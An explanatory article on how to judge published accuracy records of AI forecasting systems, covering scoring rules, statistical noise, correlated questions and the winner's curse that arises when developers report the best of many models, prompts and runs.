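# Judging AI forecasting track records when many models, prompts and runs were tried

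## How AI forecasts are scored and how noisy the scores are

AI forecasting is the use of language models, the AI systems behind chatbots like ChatGPT, to estimate the probabilities of future events, such as a party winning an election or a share price passing some level. An AI forecaster, or bot, is a language model plus the prompts, search tools and code around it. Start-ups, investment firms, AI laboratories and hobbyists build these forecasters and publish records of their accuracy. By November 2026, the best records had led Alexander (2026) to write in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI forecasters equal or beat top human performance on traditional forecasting questions. The reliability of any one record depends partly on how many models, prompts and runs the developer tried before choosing which to publish, since the best of many results tends to overstate the forecaster's accuracy.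 The size of this overstatement depends on how much scores vary by chance.

Claims about AI forecasters usually take the form "our system beat the crowd". For example, in August 2025 a research group at the investment firm Bridgewater ran its forecaster on open prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event occurs, so the price serves as the crowd's probability. The group compared the two using the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), averaged over questions, so lower is better. On the 64 markets that closed within days, *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 0.1002 for the system and 0.1111 for the market price. The system was ahead, but Alur and colleagues added that 64 markets were too few to tell the two apart statistically.

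To judge such a claim, a reader needs to know what the system was, what else its builders could have entered in its place, what the score rewards, and how much the gap of 0.0109 might have changed on a different set of 64 questions. The reader also needs to know who the crowd was. The same system scored worse than market prices on a larger set of 1,610 past questions (0.1258 against 0.1106), but slightly better than superforecasters, people who were among the most accurate in earlier forecasting tournaments, on the public benchmark ForecastBench. In July 2026 a system from the start-up Cassi ranked above the superforecasters' median on ForecastBench's market questions, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. Yet *The copier line*, an analysis of the same benchmark, found that 442 of its 527 forecasters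 scored worse than the market price they had been shown, and that none demonstrably beat it.

### What an AI forecaster consists of

Metaculus, a forecasting platform that runs tournaments for people and bots, enters some simple bots of its own. They search the internet, put the results into a prompt of about thirty lines, ask the model for a forecast five times and submit a combination of the five answers.

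In Bridgewater's more complex system, ten copies of a model research each question separately, each choosing its next search based on what it has already found. A supervising model then checks their reasoning for disagreements and runs further searches to settle them. If it is highly confident in its revised forecast, that forecast replaces the average of the ten. Finally, Platt scaling moves the probability away from 50%, because language models tend to hedge. It multiplies the log odds (the logarithm of the ratio of the probability to its complement) by a constant, here √3, which turns a forecast of 70% into about 81%.

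Each part is a point of choice. Alur and colleagues measured the effect of many of them:

| Choice | Options compared | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | GPT-4o / GPT-5 / o3 | 0.1485 / 0.1412 / 0.1242 |
| Search | none / fixed queries / queries chosen by the model | 0.1230 / 0.1174 / 0.1140 |
| Combining runs | one run / mean of ten / median of ten | 0.1182 / 0.1140 / 0.1138 |
| Supervisor | merges the forecasts / searches further first | 0.1168 / 0.1125 |
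| Final correction | none / Platt scaling | 0.1140 / 0.1076 |
| Market price | hidden / shown to the model | 0.085 / 0.075 |

Scores can't be compared across rows because the rows use different question sets. The base models answered the 1,610 market questions, the market-price test used a small subset of ForecastBench, and the rest used 498 ForecastBench questions. The range within every row is larger than 0.0034, the system's lead over superforecasters on the 498 questions. Alur and colleagues were aware of the danger of tuning to the benchmark. They took √3 from earlier theoretical work, although a constant of 2.27, fitted to the benchmark itself, would have scored slightly better.

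Other developers have similar choices. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) lists a dozen settings for one forecaster, including the search engine, the model's thinking level, the number of trials and whether the model sees a crowd forecast. Twelve settings with only two options each would allow 4,096 versions. Each version is a variant, and a run is one execution of a variant on a set of questions. Repeated runs differ because model outputs are partly random. A try is any variant, run or analysis whose result the developer could have chosen to report.

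### Four ways to score a forecast

*Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) introduces its benchmark with an example in which a forecaster gives an event 80%, the market gives it 60%, and the event happens. The forecaster's Brier score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and the market's is (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. Someone who answers 50% to everything scores 0.25.

The Brier score is "proper", meaning that a forecaster gets the best (lowest) expected score by stating its honest probability. If the event's true probability is q and the forecast is p, the expected score is (p − q)² + q(1 − q), which is smallest at p = q. The second term does not depend on skill, so a forecaster who knows that an event has exactly an 80% chance, and states 80%, still expects a score of 0.16. Much of any Brier score therefore reflects how uncertain the questions were, and scores from different question sets are weak evidence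 of which forecaster is better.

The logarithmic score is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. Higher is better and zero is perfect. In the example, the forecaster gets ln 0.8 = −0.22 and the market gets ln 0.6 = −0.51. This rule is also proper, but it penalizes overconfidence far more heavily. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* compares forecasts of 99% and 99.9%. The 99.9% forecast scores 0.009 higher if the event happens and 2.3 lower if it does not.

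Metaculus bases its tournament scores on the log score. The peer score is 100 times the difference between a forecaster's log score and the average log score of everyone else on the question. If a third forecaster at 50% joins the example, the one at 80% earns 100 × (−0.22 + 0.60), or about 38 points, while the one at 50% gets −33 and the other gets −5. Peer scores on a question always sum to zero, so a bot's peer score depends on who else entered.

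With only two competitors, the peer score equals the head-to-head score, which is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probabilities they gave to the actual outcome. Suppose the forecaster gave an event 80% and the other competitor gave it 60%. If the event happens, the forecaster scores 100 × ln(0.8/0.6), or 29 points. If it doesn't, the forecaster scores 100 × ln(0.2/0.4), or −69 points. For small gaps, one point means roughly a 1% relative difference in the probability given to the actual outcome.

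Those two results also show how noisy the scores are. If 80% was the true probability, the better forecaster gains 29 points four times in five and loses 69 points one time in five. Its average gain is 9 points a question, with a standard deviation of 39, so the worse forecaster can easily be ahead after one question, or even ten.

### Comparing two forecasters question by question

Question difficulty affects both forecasters, so it makes sense to compare them by taking the difference between their scores on each question and averaging the differences. If the differences have standard deviation s across questions and the questions are independent, the variances add, so the sum of n differences has variance ns². The average is that sum divided by n, so its variance is ns²/n², or s²/n. The standard error of the average difference, its typical distance from the true gap, is the square root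 of that, s/√n.

In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) explains why comparing forecasters' scores question by question is better than comparing two separately computed averages. The variance of a difference is Var(A) + Var(B) − 2Cov(A, B), and an analyst who has only the two averages must leave out the covariance term. If both forecasters' scores vary equally and have a correlation of 0.9, pairing cuts the variance to a tenth. Forecasters' scores are likely to be highly correlated, because an event that nobody expected worsens everyone's score.

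Alur and colleagues tested their ForecastBench result this way. They took the question-level differences between their system and the superforecasters, shifted them to average zero, and drew 10,000 random resamples to see how often chance alone would produce a gap as large as the real one. The p-value was 0.15, so equally good forecasters would show a gap at least that large about 15% of the time.

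In the spring 2026 contest between bots and people on Metaculus, a team of ten bots, picked on separate questions, faced ten Pro forecasters, whom Metaculus recruits for a strong record on its platform and clear reasoning. Over 99 shared questions, the bot team averaged −1.25 head-to-head points, with a 95% interval from −4.87 to 2.37. The interval extends 3.62 points either side of the average, which is 1.98 standard errors for 99 questions, so the standard error was about 1.8 points. Multiplying this by √99 gives a standard deviation of about 18 points for the differences on individual questions, more than fourteen times the average gap.

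How many questions would it take to detect a true gap of 1.25 points? By convention an analyst accepts a 5% risk of declaring a gap where none exists, and wants an 80% chance (the test's "power") of finding one that does. The first condition requires the observed average to lie at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To clear that line 80% of the time, the true gap has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond it, which makes 2.80 in all. Setting the gap δ equal to 2.80 × s/√n and solving for n gives

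n = (2.80 × s/δ)²

This is Miller's sample-size formula in its simplest form. With s at 18.15 and δ at 1.25, n is about 1,650 independent questions, or nearly seventeen seasons of 99. A single season had roughly a one-in-ten chance of detecting a true gap that small. It had 80% power to detect a gap of about 5 points, which is why the Pros' 20-point lead a year earlier showed up clearly. The spring result is compatible with a Pro lead of almost 5 points and with a bot lead of more than 2, so it does not establish that the two teams were equal.

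The number of questions needed grows with the inverse square of the gap. Wilson (2026) reported in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* that the Pros led by 0.26 points. If the spread were the same as in the spring season, confirming a lead of that size would take about 38,000 questions. The same rule applies to Brier scores. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculate that detecting an edge of 0.02 over the market takes about 350 resolved predictions, and detecting an edge of 0.01 takes about four times as many. By that scaling, and if the spread was similar, detecting Bridgewater's edge of 0.0109 would have taken about 1,200 closed markets, but Bridgewater had 64.

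All this counts only the luck of which questions came up and how they resolved. The model's own randomness adds more noise. Miller splits the variance of an average score into one part from the questions and another from the answers, and the answer part shrinks when the model answers each question several times. In Miller's example of a test with right-or-wrong answers and evenly spread difficulty, going from one answer per question to four halves the total variance, and no number of repeats can remove more than two thirds of it. Alur and colleagues found that a single forecast per question gave highly variable results even when averaged over 1,610 questions, and they acknowledge that their p-values leave this variation out. The omission seems to be common, since *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a finding by Messing that standard errors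 from typical language-model evaluations are 40 to 60% too small. At that rate, a lead that looks like two standard errors is really 0.8 to 1.2 standard errors.

### Questions that share a cause

The formula s/√n also assumes that questions are independent, and forecasting questions often are not. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Goel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of questions asked in 2023 about American politics in 2025. A large share of the answers depend on who wins one presidential election. A forecaster that leaned towards the winner gets credit on every such question for a single good guess.

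When groups of questions are equal in size, the variance of the average score difference is 1 + (m − 1)r times what it would be for independent questions, where m is the number of questions in each group and r is the correlation between score differences within a group. With 100 questions in ten groups of ten and r = 0.3, the factor is 3.7, so the 100 questions carry as much information as 27 independent ones. With the same factor, the spring example would need about 6,100 questions instead of 1,650. At r = 1, each group counts as one question. Because r applies to differences in score, a surprise election result mostly cancels out if both forecasters gave the same odds on the election and drew the same consequences from it, since it changes both scores similarly.

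Analysts can allow for this dependence by treating each group of related questions as the unit, a method known as clustered standard errors. On a reading test with several questions about each passage, Miller found that clustering made the standard error three times as large. Metaculus gives highly correlated questions less weight in its tournaments. Many published records are not adjusted for dependence, which can be easy to miss. For instance, Bridgewater's 1,610 market questions are 322 markets with five forecast dates each. Alur and colleagues describe resampling single questions. If the five score differences within a market were perfectly correlated, the true standard error would be √5 (about 2.2) times the one that method gives.

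### Random error, selection and leaked answers

The random error discussed so far raises a score as often as it lowers it, and it shrinks with more independent questions. Leaked answers always make forecasts look better than they are, and adding equally leaky questions doesn't reduce this bias. Leaks occur in backtests, where the questions have already resolved and a search tool may return a page that someone updated after the supposed forecast date.

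When only the best of many results is reported, random error can make an AI forecaster look better than it is, even if no single test had a leak or any other flaw. If twenty variants with exactly the Pros' skill all answered the 99 spring questions, their true gap from the Pros would be zero, but with a standard error of 1.8 points some would finish ahead and some behind. A developer who published only the top variant would probably report a lead. The score would be calculated correctly, but its 95% interval would not account for the other nineteen variants.

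## How far the best of many tries overstates skill

If the errors of those twenty variants are independent and normally distributed, the top one will score, on average, 1.87 standard errors above its true level. With a standard error of 1.8 points, its developer could expect to publish a lead of about 3.4 points over Pros who are exactly as good. The tendency of the best of several observed scores to exceed the winner's true skill is called the winner's curse. The name comes from auctions in which several bidders estimate the value of the same item, where the highest bidder is usually the one who overestimated most and so tends to overpay.

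### When all variants are equally good

Suppose k variants share the same true skill μ, and higher scores are better. Each observed score is μ + σZ, where σ is the standard error and Z is a random draw from the standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1). Since μ is the same for every variant, the highest score simply belongs to the variant with the largest error, as Arbuzov (2026) explains in *Decision System Engineering*. On average the best score is therefore

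μ + σ × m(k)

where m(k) is the expected maximum of k standard normal draws.

With two draws, the larger one equals their average plus half the distance between them. The average is zero in expectation and the distance is 2/√π, or about 1.13, so m(2) is 0.56. For larger k, the chance that all the draws fall below some value x is Φ(x)^k, where Φ(x) is the chance that a single draw does. Differentiating this gives the probability density of the maximum, and averaging x over that density gives

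m(k) = ∫ x · k · Φ(x)^(k−1) · φ(x) dx

where φ is the standard normal density. A computer can evaluate the integral. Cook (2026), in *Calculating the expected range of normal samples*, lists the expected gap between the highest and lowest of k draws, which is twice m(k) because the normal curve is symmetric. Cook's gaps of 3.078 for ten draws and 5.015 for 100 give maximums of 1.54 and 2.51. For 27 draws the maximum is about 2.0.

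Meta privately tested 27 versions of its Llama 4 model before one release, according to earlier research that Yang and Chen (2026) cite in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, so 27 is a realistic number of tries. Suppose a developer tests 27 variants of an AI forecaster on 250 questions, and all are exactly as accurate as a crowd forecast. On each question, the developer subtracts each variant's Brier score from the crowd's, so a positive difference favors the variant. If a variant's differences have a standard deviation of 0.15 across questions, their mean has a standard error of 0.15/√250, or 0.0095. The best variant will then appear about 0.019 better than the crowd.

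These numbers are illustrative, but the result is large for this field, where Alur and colleagues reported a lead of 0.0034 over superforecasters. The table extends the example to other numbers of tries, and its fourth column covers similar variants, which are discussed later.

| Tries | Expected maximum m(k) | Apparent lead, independent errors | Apparent lead, errors correlated at 0.8 | Chance of at least one false "significant" lead, independent errors |
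|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5% |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.008 | 0.004 | 14% |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.015 | 0.007 | 40% |
| 27 | 2.00 | 0.019 | 0.0085 | 75% |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.024 | 0.011 | 99% |

The first few tries inflate the best score the most. Going from one try to three adds 0.85 standard errors, while going from 27 to 100 adds only 0.5. *A Selection Premium Decomposition for the Expected Maximum of Random Walks* (de la Pena, Lin and de la Peña, 2026) derives an upper bound on this inflation that grows with the square root of the logarithm of the number of models. Even a developer who tried all 4,096 combinations of twelve two-way settings would gain only about 3.6 standard errors from luck, and less in practice because the combinations would be so similar.

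Brier differences on single questions are not normally distributed, because a confident miss adds a far larger penalty than a typical question does. Averages over 250 independent questions are much closer to normal, as the formula requires. Where the approximation is doubtful, *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (2026) gives limits that hold for any shape of error distribution.

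The last column of the table concerns significance tests. If a variant has no true lead, a one-sided test at the 5% level, which looks only for leads, has a 5% chance of finding a false one. Across k independent tests, the chance of at least one false lead is 1 − 0.95^k, which is 75% for 27 tries. In the more common two-sided test, half of the false alarms are deficits, so the chance of at least one false lead in 27 tries is about 50%. The two-sided test requires a lead of 1.96 standard errors, or 0.0186 in the example, so the average winner would just pass.

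A noisy score has an advantage in such a contest. Arbuzov imagines ten bidders, one of whom knows exactly what the item is worth. That bidder wins only if the other nine all guess too low, which happens about once in 500 auctions. Likewise, a forecaster with a very long record would seldom top a list with nine equally good forecasters who have short records.

### When the tries resemble each other

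Several prompts for the same model mostly do well and badly on the same questions, so their errors are not independent. If every pair of variants has correlation ρ, each variant's error can be split into two parts:

error = σ × (√ρ × Z₀ + √(1−ρ) × Zᵢ)

Z₀ is luck that all the variants share, such as a set of questions that happened to suit the underlying model. Zᵢ is the luck of one variant. The shared part raises or lowers every score equally, so it has no effect on which variant wins, and it averages out to zero. Only the individual parts compete, and the expected overstatement becomes

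σ × √(1−ρ) × m(k)

*Selection Bias Correction and Effect Size Estimation under Dependence* (2014) proves this using an earlier result by Owen and Steck. At ρ = 0.8, the square root of 1 − ρ is 0.45, so the best of the 27 variants appears 0.0085 better than the crowd instead of 0.019. The chance of at least one false lead in a one-sided test falls from 75% to about 21%.

This inflation can also be expressed as an effective number of tries, meaning the number of independent tries that would inflate the best score as much as the actual, correlated ones do. Here it is between three and four. Yang and Chen use a stricter measure, based on how large a lead must be to count as significant after 27 tries. Depending on the correlation they assume, that threshold matches the one for 5 to 19 independent tries. Counts based on significance thresholds are higher because similar variants are closer to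 independent in their rare, extreme scores than in their typical ones.

Repeated runs of one variant are probably more alike than different variants are. In *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026), averaging ten runs of a forecaster built on GPT-5.1 improved its Brier score only from 0.152 to 0.142. Averaging ten runs removes nine tenths of the random variation between them, so averaging an unlimited number of runs would still give a score of about 0.141. That remaining score comes from misjudgments the runs share and from the unpredictability of the events.

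Rewording a prompt may not add much variety either. For *LLM-SoccerArena*, Schröder, Schweisthal and colleagues (2026) had seven language models forecast all 104 matches of the 2026 World Cup. Some prompts asked for the most likely scoreline first and others for probabilities first. The order changed the average Brier score by 0.0008. The 95% interval for that difference was about a twentieth as wide as the interval for a single model's score, which suggests that both prompts did well and badly on the same matches.

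Switching to another company's model helps less than one might expect. The probabilities from the seven models, each from a different developer, had an average correlation of 0.94. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (Spiro, 2026) compared older models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on 568 Metaculus questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, against a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Some of that similarity comes from defining the error as the forecast minus the outcome, since a surprising outcome then shifts every model's error in the same direction. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025), which used multiple-choice questions, found that models make more similar mistakes when they share a developer or base architecture, and when they are more accurate.

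Different training seems to make forecasts less alike. Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues (2026), in *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd*, compared five forecasters on 113 Metaculus questions. Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 gave similar probabilities, while Grok 4 and an open-weight model fine-tuned on forecasting questions differed more. Grok 4 was only third in accuracy, but removing it from the best five-forecast team hurt the team's accuracy more than removing any other member, because its errors partly canceled the others'. Such variety helps a developer who averages forecasts, but it gives one who publishes only the best single result more chances to get lucky. The team was the best of 101 combinations that Aitchison and colleagues scored on the same 113 questions, so the winner's curse probably inflates its score somewhat too, though the combinations overlap heavily. They consider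 the order of the members' contributions more reliable than the sizes.

The formula needs the correlation between errors in the score that decides the winner, so none of these correlations can go straight into it. Yang and Chen fine-tuned five versions of a small model and tested them on 14,042 general-knowledge questions and 1,319 math problems. Across all the questions pooled, the versions' answers had a correlation of 0.90, but the correlation for the overall score was only 0.46. The overall score gave the two tests equal weight, and the smaller math test contributed 91% of that score's random error. A forecasting record that gives equal weight to a few election questions and a large batch of price questions could have the same problem. The gap does not always appear. When Yang and Chen resampled whole subjects of the general-knowledge test instead of single questions, the correlation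 for the overall score rose to 0.92.

Comparing every variant with the same crowd also makes their results correlated, because a lucky run by the crowd makes all 27 look worse at once. Even if the variants' and crowd's scores were all independent and equally noisy, subtracting the crowd's score from each variant's would give the differences a correlation of 0.5. In the example, that would reduce the overstatement to 0.013, so 0.019 is better read as a ceiling than as a typical value.

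Real variants won't all be equally similar, so an average correlation can mislead. For example, 26 near-copies and one unusual variant have a high average correlation, but the unusual one still gives the developer a second chance at a lucky score. Yang and Chen recommend using the lowest correlation between any two variants, which errs on the side of assuming too much luck.

### When some variants really are better

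Developers try variants because they expect some to be better, and often they are right. In the World Cup study, giving the models web search improved the Brier score by 0.023, with a 95% interval from 0.004 to 0.040. When variants differ in skill, picking the top scorer is a sensible way to find a good forecaster, but its score still needs discounting.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, studied this problem for decisions in general. They simulated a choice among three options with evenly spaced true values, where each estimate had an error with a standard deviation of 1. "Disappointment" is the amount by which the chosen option's estimate exceeds its true value. Smith and Winkler (2007) later corrected an error in the simulation that had made the disappointment look too small. With the corrected figures:

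| Gap between neighboring options | Chance of choosing the best | Average disappointment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0.85 |
| 0.4 | 50% | 0.78 |
| 1 | 73% | 0.54 |
| 2 | 92% | 0.21 |
| 3 | 98% | 0.07 |

As the gaps in skill between variants grow, the top scorer is more often the best variant, but its score's overstatement of its skill shrinks slowly. When the gap equals one standard error, the top scorer is the best variant almost three times in four, yet its score still overstates its skill by more than half a standard error on average. De la Pena and colleagues prove that real differences in skill can only reduce the overstatement compared with equally skilled variants.

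With many variants, the size of the discount depends on how much of the variation in scores is real. Suppose true skill varies across variants with standard deviation τ and follows a normal distribution. Arbuzov calls the real share of the variance the reliability:

λ = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Because of regression to the mean, the best estimate of a variant's true skill lies a fraction λ of the way from the average score of all the variants to the variant's own score. The winner's score overstates its skill by σ × √(1−λ) × m(k), which reduces to the earlier formula when λ is zero.

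Suppose the 27 variants in the example match the crowd on average, but their true skill varies with a standard deviation of 0.0095, the same as the standard error. If the errors are independent, the observed scores have a standard deviation of √2 × 0.0095, or 0.0134, and the best variant is on average 0.027 ahead of the crowd. The reliability is one half, so about half of that lead is real and half is luck. The developer still gained by choosing this variant, because a random pick would have had an expected lead of zero. But on 250 new questions, the variant's expected lead is only 0.013, and someone who saw only the two results might wrongly conclude that the forecaster had become worse. The worst variant would seem to improve for the same reason.

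When the variants' errors are correlated, the developer more often picks a good one, because shared luck doesn't affect the comparison between them. At ρ = 0.8, the winner's real lead averages 0.017, and luck adds only 0.0035.

Someone who only has to choose a forecaster can often ignore the discount. *Valuing Winners* (2026) points out that a decision maker who wants to minimize regret needs to select the best option but doesn't need an accurate estimate of its value. But an accurate estimate matters to a customer deciding whether the forecaster is worth its price, or to a reader judging whether AI has overtaken a human crowd. Smith and Winkler recommend using Bayesian methods to shrink estimates, which is one of several corrections available when the number of tries is known.

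The winner's published score overstates its skill because it includes the same errors that helped the winner get chosen. According to *The random analyst* (2026), if a developer chooses on one measure and reports another, the overstatement is proportional to the correlation between the first measure and the error in the second. If the developer chooses on one set of questions and reports the score on an independent set, that correlation is zero and there is no overstatement.

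### Why more questions help slowly

The standard error is s/√n, so the overstatement for equal variants is m(k) × √(1−ρ) × s/√n. Halving the overstatement takes four times as many questions. In the example with independent errors, it would fall from 0.019 with 250 questions to 0.0095 with 1,000 and 0.0047 with 4,000. The same rule applies to leaderboards of general AI ability. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026) estimate in *SOTA or Luck?* that the top scores on 14 benchmarks are between 0.09 and 3.86 percentage points too high.

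Developers can usually add variants much faster than questions, because they can write another prompt in minutes and run it on the same 250 questions, but have to wait for new events to resolve. Going from 27 tries to 100 raises the overstatement by a quarter, and they would need about 394 questions instead of 250 to bring it back down.

The overstatement grows when questions share a cause. Grouped as in the earlier example (groups of ten, correlation 0.3), the 250 questions would count as about 68 independent ones. The standard error would be 0.018 instead of 0.0095, and the best of 27 equally good variants with independent errors would appear about 0.036 better than the crowd.

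## Choosing among prompts, runs and checkpoints

Developers can accumulate many tries without meaning to. Five prompts, three models and two search providers make 30 variants, and running each variant three times gives 90 results. How much choosing among these results inflates the published score depends on which questions the developer used to choose.

Developers can safely use separate development questions to choose a prompt, run or checkpoint, as long as the published score comes from held-out questions that played no part in the choice. Development questions need not be scarce. Metaculus runs MiniBench, a series of automatically generated questions that resolve quickly. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* (2026) reports that 54% of participants found it useful for trying out changes.

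### Prompt wording

*Prompt Engineering Large Language Models' Forecasting Capabilities* (Schoenegger, Jones and colleagues, 2025) tested 38 prompts on four models (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3.5 Haiku, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B), using 100 ForecastBench questions that resolved in December 2024. A control prompt only asked for a probability. Most of the other 37 added a single idea, such as reasoning step by step, starting from how often similar events have happened, or telling the model that the forecast matters a great deal to the user.

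Schoenegger and colleagues preregistered two analyses. In the main one, which allowed for differences between questions and between models, no prompt significantly beat the control. The largest improvement in Brier score, 0.014, came from asking the model in how many of 100 similar cases the event would occur. Each prompt's estimate had a standard error of about 0.0055, so the best of 37 equally good prompts could appear up to 0.012 better through luck. Two prompts did significantly worse than the control. Asking for explicit Bayesian updating worsened the score by 0.030, and asking the model to propose several answers and select the best worsened it by 0.033. The p-values in the published table seem to have been corrected for multiple tests twice, but with a single correction the best prompt still has p = 0.13.

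The second analysis was simpler and more lenient, treating the roughly 390 answers to each prompt as independent even though they covered only 100 questions. Nine prompts beat the control at the 5% level, and three of them remained significant after correcting for the number of tests: the "100 similar cases" prompt, one that started from base rates, and one that asked for a general principle first.

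For Study 2, Schoenegger and colleagues combined the nine promising prompts into ten longer ones. They added three from OpenAI's and Anthropic's automatic prompt tools and five from earlier forecasting research, and tested all 18 on the original models plus the reasoning models o1 and o1-mini. Again, no prompt significantly beat the control in the preregistered analysis. The best prompt, which merged all the ideas from research on human judgment, gained 0.009. A prompt written by superforecasters made the forecasts worse by 0.023. In Study 1, the prompts to start from base rates and to reason step by step had each gained 0.011, but the prompt that combined them matched the control.

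Study 2 reused the 100 questions from Study 1, so it was not an independent test. The reuse favored the combined prompts, because any chance advantage their component prompts had on those questions could carry over. The finding that the combined prompts did not beat the control is therefore more convincing. But the models answered without search results, and their Brier scores were about 0.21, not far from the 0.25 that always forecasting 50% would give. Better wording may help more when a model has evidence to use.

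Later tests that gave models news articles had mixed results. *Analysis of Automated Prompt Engineering for Forecasting* (christian and Wilson, 2025) describes a program that tried 100 prompts on 112 development questions, repeatedly asking a language model to alter and combine the five best. The top few were then tested on 230 other questions. The best prompt for GPT-4.1 scored 21.5 on these, compared with 15.0 for Metaculus's standard prompt. DeepSeek-R1 did better with the standard prompt. Because the questions were still open, these scores measured agreement with the Metaculus crowd instead of accuracy.

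Using separate questions removed the luck of choosing among 100 prompts, but it could not show that agreeing with the crowd makes a bot more accurate. Metaculus reports that in the fall 2025 tournament the optimized GPT-4.1 prompt averaged 2.8 points a question and the standard prompt 4.7. That difference may be noise, and in spring 2026 a GPT-4.1 bot with an optimized prompt came seventh among 65 bots that Metaculus ran, ahead of some newer models. The most consistent finding is that prompts labeled "Bayesian" did poorly in both of Metaculus's prompt searches, though the samples were small.

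### Models and reasoning effort

The choice of model has usually mattered more than the wording of the prompt. When Metaculus ranked its 65 spring bots, GPT-5.1 at high reasoning effort, a setting that allows longer reasoning, came first with an average peer score of 11.3 (95% interval 7.2 to 15.5). Claude Sonnet 4.5 came second with 8.9. A developer could reasonably pick GPT-5.1, but should expect it to score below 11.3 next season, because the highest of 65 scores is probably partly due to luck.

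Metaculus ran eight of the models at both standard and higher effort, and the higher-effort version won all eight comparisons. If effort made no difference and the comparisons were independent, the chance of that would be 1 in 2⁸, or 0.4%. Metaculus cautions that they were not independent, since every bot answered the same questions. If longer thinking happened to help on those particular questions, it would have helped all eight higher-effort versions. If the eight comparisons were only as informative as four independent ones, the chance would be 1 in 16, or about 6%.

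The result still favors higher effort, partly because Metaculus reported every pair. Someone who quoted only the GPT-5.1 pair would report a gain of 6.8 points, but the gain was 2.7 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and about 2 for GPT-5.2.

### Search providers

Metaculus also ran DeepSeek-R1 with eleven search setups in the same tournament. Perplexity's Sonar Pro came first with 3.5 points a question and a 95% interval from −2.0 to 9.0. The news search service AskNews followed with 3.2. Even the interval for a version with no search overlapped AskNews's. In three earlier seasons, the winning provider changed each season, as one would expect if the providers were about equally good. If a developer tried all eleven setups and published the winner's score on those questions, that score would mostly reflect luck.

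Choosing a provider for reasons unrelated to its score, such as price or speed, avoids this problem. The forecaster in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* uses the Brave search engine mainly because Brave can reliably exclude pages dated after the forecast.

### Features of successful bots

Developers also look for good choices by studying the bots that did well. For Metaculus' *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best*, 58 bot makers described how they had built their spring 2026 entries. Metaculus correlated 33 features with average peer score, using 42 bots that had each answered at least 100 scored questions. Four features had p-values below 0.05:

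- using GPT-5.4 for the final forecast (r = 0.42, p = 0.007)
- checking similar questions or prediction markets (r = 0.34, p = 0.031)
- scraping web pages (r = 0.33, p = 0.032)
- spending more hours on development (r = 0.32, p = 0.039)

If none of the 33 features mattered, one or two would typically still have p-values below 0.05. Four or more would do so about 8% of the time if the features were independent. None of the four remained significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among the results called significant. Counting GPT-5.4 as significant would have required a limit of 24%, and Metaculus had set its limit at 5%.

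The sample also overrepresented prize winners, because Metaculus required them to respond. Of the respondents analyzed in *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best*, 62% had won a prize, compared with 28% of all participating bot owners. Correlations can also have indirect causes. For instance, bot makers who quickly adopted GPT-5.4 may have been more diligent in other ways.

Metaculus had surveyed 39 developers after the fall 2025 tournament, so it is possible to see how some of that season's correlations held up:

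| Feature | Correlation with score, fall 2025 | Correlation with score, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capping very high and low probabilities | 0.48 (prize winners only) | −0.03 |
| Calculating base rates rigorously | 0.38 (prize winners only) | 0.02 |
| Number of research sources | 0.42 | 0.19 |
| Hours of development | 0.08 | 0.32 |

The two surveys used different groups and slightly different scores, so this is not a strict replication, but the three features that looked strongest in the fall all weakened, two of them to almost nothing. This pattern is consistent with the winner's curse, which can arise from choosing features as well as from choosing forecasters. Metaculus treats the spring results mainly as a source of hypotheses, and the four leading features would be sensible to test in a later season.

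### Testing one component at a time

A controlled experiment avoids much of this confusion by changing one part of a forecaster and keeping the rest the same. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* takes this approach with 400 past ForecastBench questions. Its forecaster searches in steps, and after each step it updates a written summary containing a probability, the evidence on each side and the questions still open. The main experiment compares the forecaster with and without this summary.

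The paper pairs its comparisons by question, which matters because question difficulty accounts for 62% of the variance in performance. It uses the Brier index, 100 × (1 − √Brier score), on which higher is better and always forecasting 50% scores 50. The overall score gives equal weight to market questions and to questions built from data series such as share prices.

| Component added or changed | Model | Change in Brier index | 95% interval |
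|---|---|---|---|
| Running summary | Gemini 3.1 Pro | +3.00 | 1.95 to 4.25 |
| Running summary | Gemini 3 Flash | +1.99 | 1.12 to 3.02 |
| Running summary | GPT-5.4 | −0.42 | −0.86 to 0.00 |
| Dropping older search history | Gemini 3.1 Pro | +2.40 | −0.17 to 4.36 |

The first three rows cover the 400 questions, and the last covers 100 others, 92 of which had complete results. On market questions alone, the summary raised Gemini 3.1 Pro's index from 78.9 to 84.2, equivalent to a drop in its Brier score from about 0.045 to 0.025.

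Components and models should be chosen together, because GPT-5.4 scored highest of the three models without the summary, while Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest with it. Testing three models with and without the summary gave six variants, and the paper compares the best one with outside forecasters on the same 400 questions. The summary's benefit for Gemini 3.1 Pro is about five standard errors, too large to come from picking the best of six. The forecaster's 2.4-point lead over Cassi's system is less secure, because it passes a 5% test that doesn't correct for the number of comparisons.

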